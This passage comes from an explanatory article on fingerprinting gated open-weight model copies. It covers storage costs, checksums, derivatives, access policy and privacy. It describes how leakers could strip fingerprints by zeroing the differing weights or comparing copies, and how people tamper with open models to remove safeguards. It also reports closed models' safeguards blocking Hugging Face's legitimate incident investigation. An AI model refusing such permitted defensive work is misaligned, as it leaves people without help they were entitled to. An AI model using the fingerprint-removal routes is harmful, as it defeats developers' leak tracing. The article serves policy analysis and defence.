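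Thinking Machines, an American AI company, also advocates staged releases. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it describes them as a way to prepare the wider community for a model, alongside support for people who defend against attacks.

Individualized copies could help a developer trace leaks during the restricted stage. Once the developer publishes an ordinary copy, anyone can tamper with it, and the result won't contain any recipient's mark. Recipients of earlier variants could also use the public copy to convert patches.

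### Storing and sending ten thousand variants

Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, which take up 1.95 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per weight. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 2 TB, and 10,000 complete variants of it would take up 20 petabytes (PB).

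The table compares five ways to supply 10,000 recipients. The figures follow from the size of the model and do not come from an actual release.

| Method | Developer stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Complete variants made in advance | 20 PB | Expensive to store and send |
| Complete variants built on request | 2 TB | Expensive to send |
| A common file and 2 GB for each recipient | 22 TB | Shows recipients where the differences are |
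| Two versions of each part of the model | 4 TB | Helps only with tracing |
| One encrypted file and a key for each recipient | 2 TB | Everyone has the same weights after decryption |

Storing 20 PB at an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month would cost $400,000 a month. The developer can avoid this cost by building each variant on request, deleting it after delivery and recreating it from its stored random number if a leak occurs.

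The cost of sending the files is harder to reduce. Ten thousand downloads of 2 TB amount to 20 PB of traffic whether or not the copies differ, but caching makes identical copies cheaper to send. A delivery network keeps copies on servers around the world, so the developer doesn't have to send the file again for each user. With torrents, users can also get pieces of the file from one another. If each recipient's file is unique, a cached copy is useless to the next recipient, and the developer has to send all 20 PB from its own servers. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, each 2 TB download takes almost four and a half hours.

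If instead only 0.1% of the weights differed between copies, the developer would need to send each recipient a billion weights, or 2 GB, for a total of 20 TB across all 10,000. Recipients could download the shared weights from a cache.

This would show each recipient exactly which weights differ. A leaker could then replace them with zeros or with estimates based on neighbouring weights. Wei and colleagues set a tenth of a model's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, so many models would probably tolerate losing a thousandth. The developer would have to vary weights that the model needs, which are harder to change safely.

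The developer could instead combine both parts before sending the file, but would then lose the benefit of caching. Two recipients could still locate many differences by comparing their copies. Reading two 2 TB files at a gigabyte per second takes just over an hour.

Storage systems often save space through deduplication, in which they divide files into blocks and store identical blocks only once. This works well if the weights that differ between copies are next to each other, but a developer may want to scatter them so that nobody can remove the mark by replacing a single section. A block of 64 kilobytes contains 32,768 weights at 16 bits each. If 0.1% of the weights differ at random positions, a block contains about 33 of them on average. The chance that a block contains none is less than one in 100 trillion, so deduplication would save almost no space.

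An older scheme for tracing documents is easier to combine with caching. *Lime* (2014), a paper on finding the source of leaked data, mentions splitting a document into parts and creating two versions of each, so that the sender can give every recipient a different combination of versions. If a developer split a 2 TB model into 2,000 parts, the two versions would total 4 TB, which a delivery network could cache. Each recipient's combination would encode 2,000 bits, slightly more than the shortest code described earlier needs to resist five colluders.

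For this to work, each version of a part must function with either version of every other part. Small changes to individual weights would meet this requirement, but reordering neurons would do so only if all the weights that have to move together were in the same part. The delivery network would also have to prevent recipients from downloading both versions of a part, because someone who had both could see the differences without another person's copy.

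Encryption would let the developer send the same file to everyone and give each approved recipient a separate key. But after decryption, every recipient would have identical weights, just as music players with unique keys all decrypt the same song. Tse and colleagues mention early research in which the graphics processor manages the keys. This might prevent users from accessing the decrypted weights, but nobody has demonstrated it for a leading model.

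### Checksums and comparable results

Developers can publish a checksum, a short value calculated from a file, so that users can check that their download is complete and unaltered. If every recipient gets a different file, a single checksum no longer works for all of them. The developer can instead send each recipient a signed checksum for their copy, which proves that the file came from the developer.

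A signed checksum doesn't prove that other recipients got an equivalent model. If all copies share one public checksum, researchers who examine their own copy know it is the same as everyone else's. If each copy has its own checksum, a dishonest developer could send one recipient a copy with a hidden flaw, and tests of other people's copies wouldn't reveal it. Recipients could compare copies to check for this, but comparing them is also the first step in removing fingerprints.

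Dividing the model into parts would ease this problem. The developer could publish checksums for both versions of all 2,000 parts, and recipients could check that each part of their copy matched one of its two official checksums. The list would have only 4,000 entries and wouldn't reveal who had received which versions. Outside experts would have to examine both versions of each part.

Individualized copies can also make research harder to reproduce. Tse and colleagues count independent replication among the benefits of open weights, though full reproduction would also require the training data and code. If two laboratories get different results from variants that behave differently, they can't tell whether the models or the experiments caused the difference. Variants that differ only in the order of their neurons give the same answers, but a statement such as "neuron 900 in layer 12 responds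 to dates" would be true only of one recipient's copy. Researchers could report results in a standard neuron order if everyone could convert their copies to it, but the same conversion would make weight patches interchangeable between copies.

A developer could give every researcher the same reference copy and individualize all other copies. That would put identical copies back into circulation, and a tampered version of the reference copy could have come from any researcher.

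### Quantized and fine-tuned derivatives

Many recipients will want a smaller, quantized version of their copy. A 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 GB instead of 2 TB. The developer could quantize each recipient's variant and check that the fingerprint is still readable. If recipients quantize their own copies, the developer has to rely on the fingerprint surviving, and some types of fingerprint survive better than others.

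Fine-tuned versions cause a bigger problem, because people often make them for others to use. If Anna publishes a fine-tuned version of her gated model, anyone can download most of what the gate was meant to protect. The agreement would therefore have to forbid such uploads, even if her version is harmless. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to re-uploaded derivatives.

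Anna could publish only an adapter, which would be useless to anyone without gated access to the model. If Ben's variant differs from hers only by a faint fingerprint, the adapter should work for him too. If the developer has reordered the neurons, Ben has to convert the adapter first. Any measure that stops adapters made for tampering from working therefore also hinders people who share adapters for legitimate purposes.

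A platform could also accept fine-tuned models and pass them on only to approved recipients. Suppose Anna uploads a model for medical questions and the platform gives it to Ben. His copy contains Anna's fingerprint, so if he leaks it, the evidence points to her. The platform would have to add a mark for Ben and record both marks. Tse and colleagues expect platforms to take over more of the identity checks once the original developer no longer controls access. To trace leaks, platforms would also need to be able to build variants and read fingerprints.

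### Whether a gated model is still open

Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download, and Özcan and colleagues use a similar definition. A gated model does not meet this definition, even though recipients can run and modify their own copies. Both groups regard gated access as an option between publishing the weights and keeping them on the developer's servers.

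One argument for this middle course is that a developer can publish the weights of a gated model later, but cannot withdraw weights that are already public. Meanwhile, approved recipients have many of the benefits of open weights. They can examine the model's internal workings, adapt it and keep confidential data on their own computers. They also don't depend on a provider that might raise its prices or retire the model.

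Özcan and colleagues would let most models stay openly available. They recommend verified downloads for leading models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, and suggest that better tracing might eventually let developers share more capable models than they otherwise would. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly proposes that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. A gate like this increases access compared with withholding the weights from everyone, but reduces it compared with an ordinary open release.

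Critics can object that gated distribution requires somebody to decide who is a legitimate researcher. Meta's categories for LLaMA favoured people affiliated with institutions over hobbyists, independent researchers and small companies. Open weights let people adapt models to languages and regions that large developers neglect, and these people may find it hardest to prove their credentials. A developer that approves applications itself could turn away researchers who might criticize its model. An independent body could make the decisions instead, but it would need funding.

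Governments may also influence who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request and shared the partners' details with the government. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its leading models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them for everyone.

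These were closed models, which a provider can switch off at any time. Someone who has already downloaded gated weights can keep using them, so the government would have less power over existing recipients. It could still pressure a developer to reject new applicants. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any US licensing system for weights should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

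More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders of computer systems need AI as capable as the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers after the safeguards of leading closed models blocked the work. An approved recipient could have done the same with gated weights, but a company that had to apply during an attack might have received them too late.

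Honest recipients also give up some privacy, because the developer's records show who has which model and possibly why. Earlier systems for tracing films and music had similar problems. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (2017) criticizes one in which the tracing authority could link a purchase to the buyer's internet address and had to ask innocent buyers to help find a leaker.

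*PSUM* (2017) describes a system that divides the information identifying a buyer among several parties. The seller extracts the fingerprint from a leaked copy, and a separate monitor uses it to find the suspected buyer's pseudonym. A judge checks the evidence and, only if the fingerprints match closely, asks a certification authority for the buyer's real name. A model's developer could adopt a similar arrangement and never learn the names of recipients who haven't leaked anything. Someone else would have to check identities, and recipients would have to trust the parties not to pool their information.

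A gate also protects less if an equally capable model is available without one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. They also point out that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. People who want a model without safeguards can then tamper with the open one, and the gate mainly inconveniences responsible applicants.
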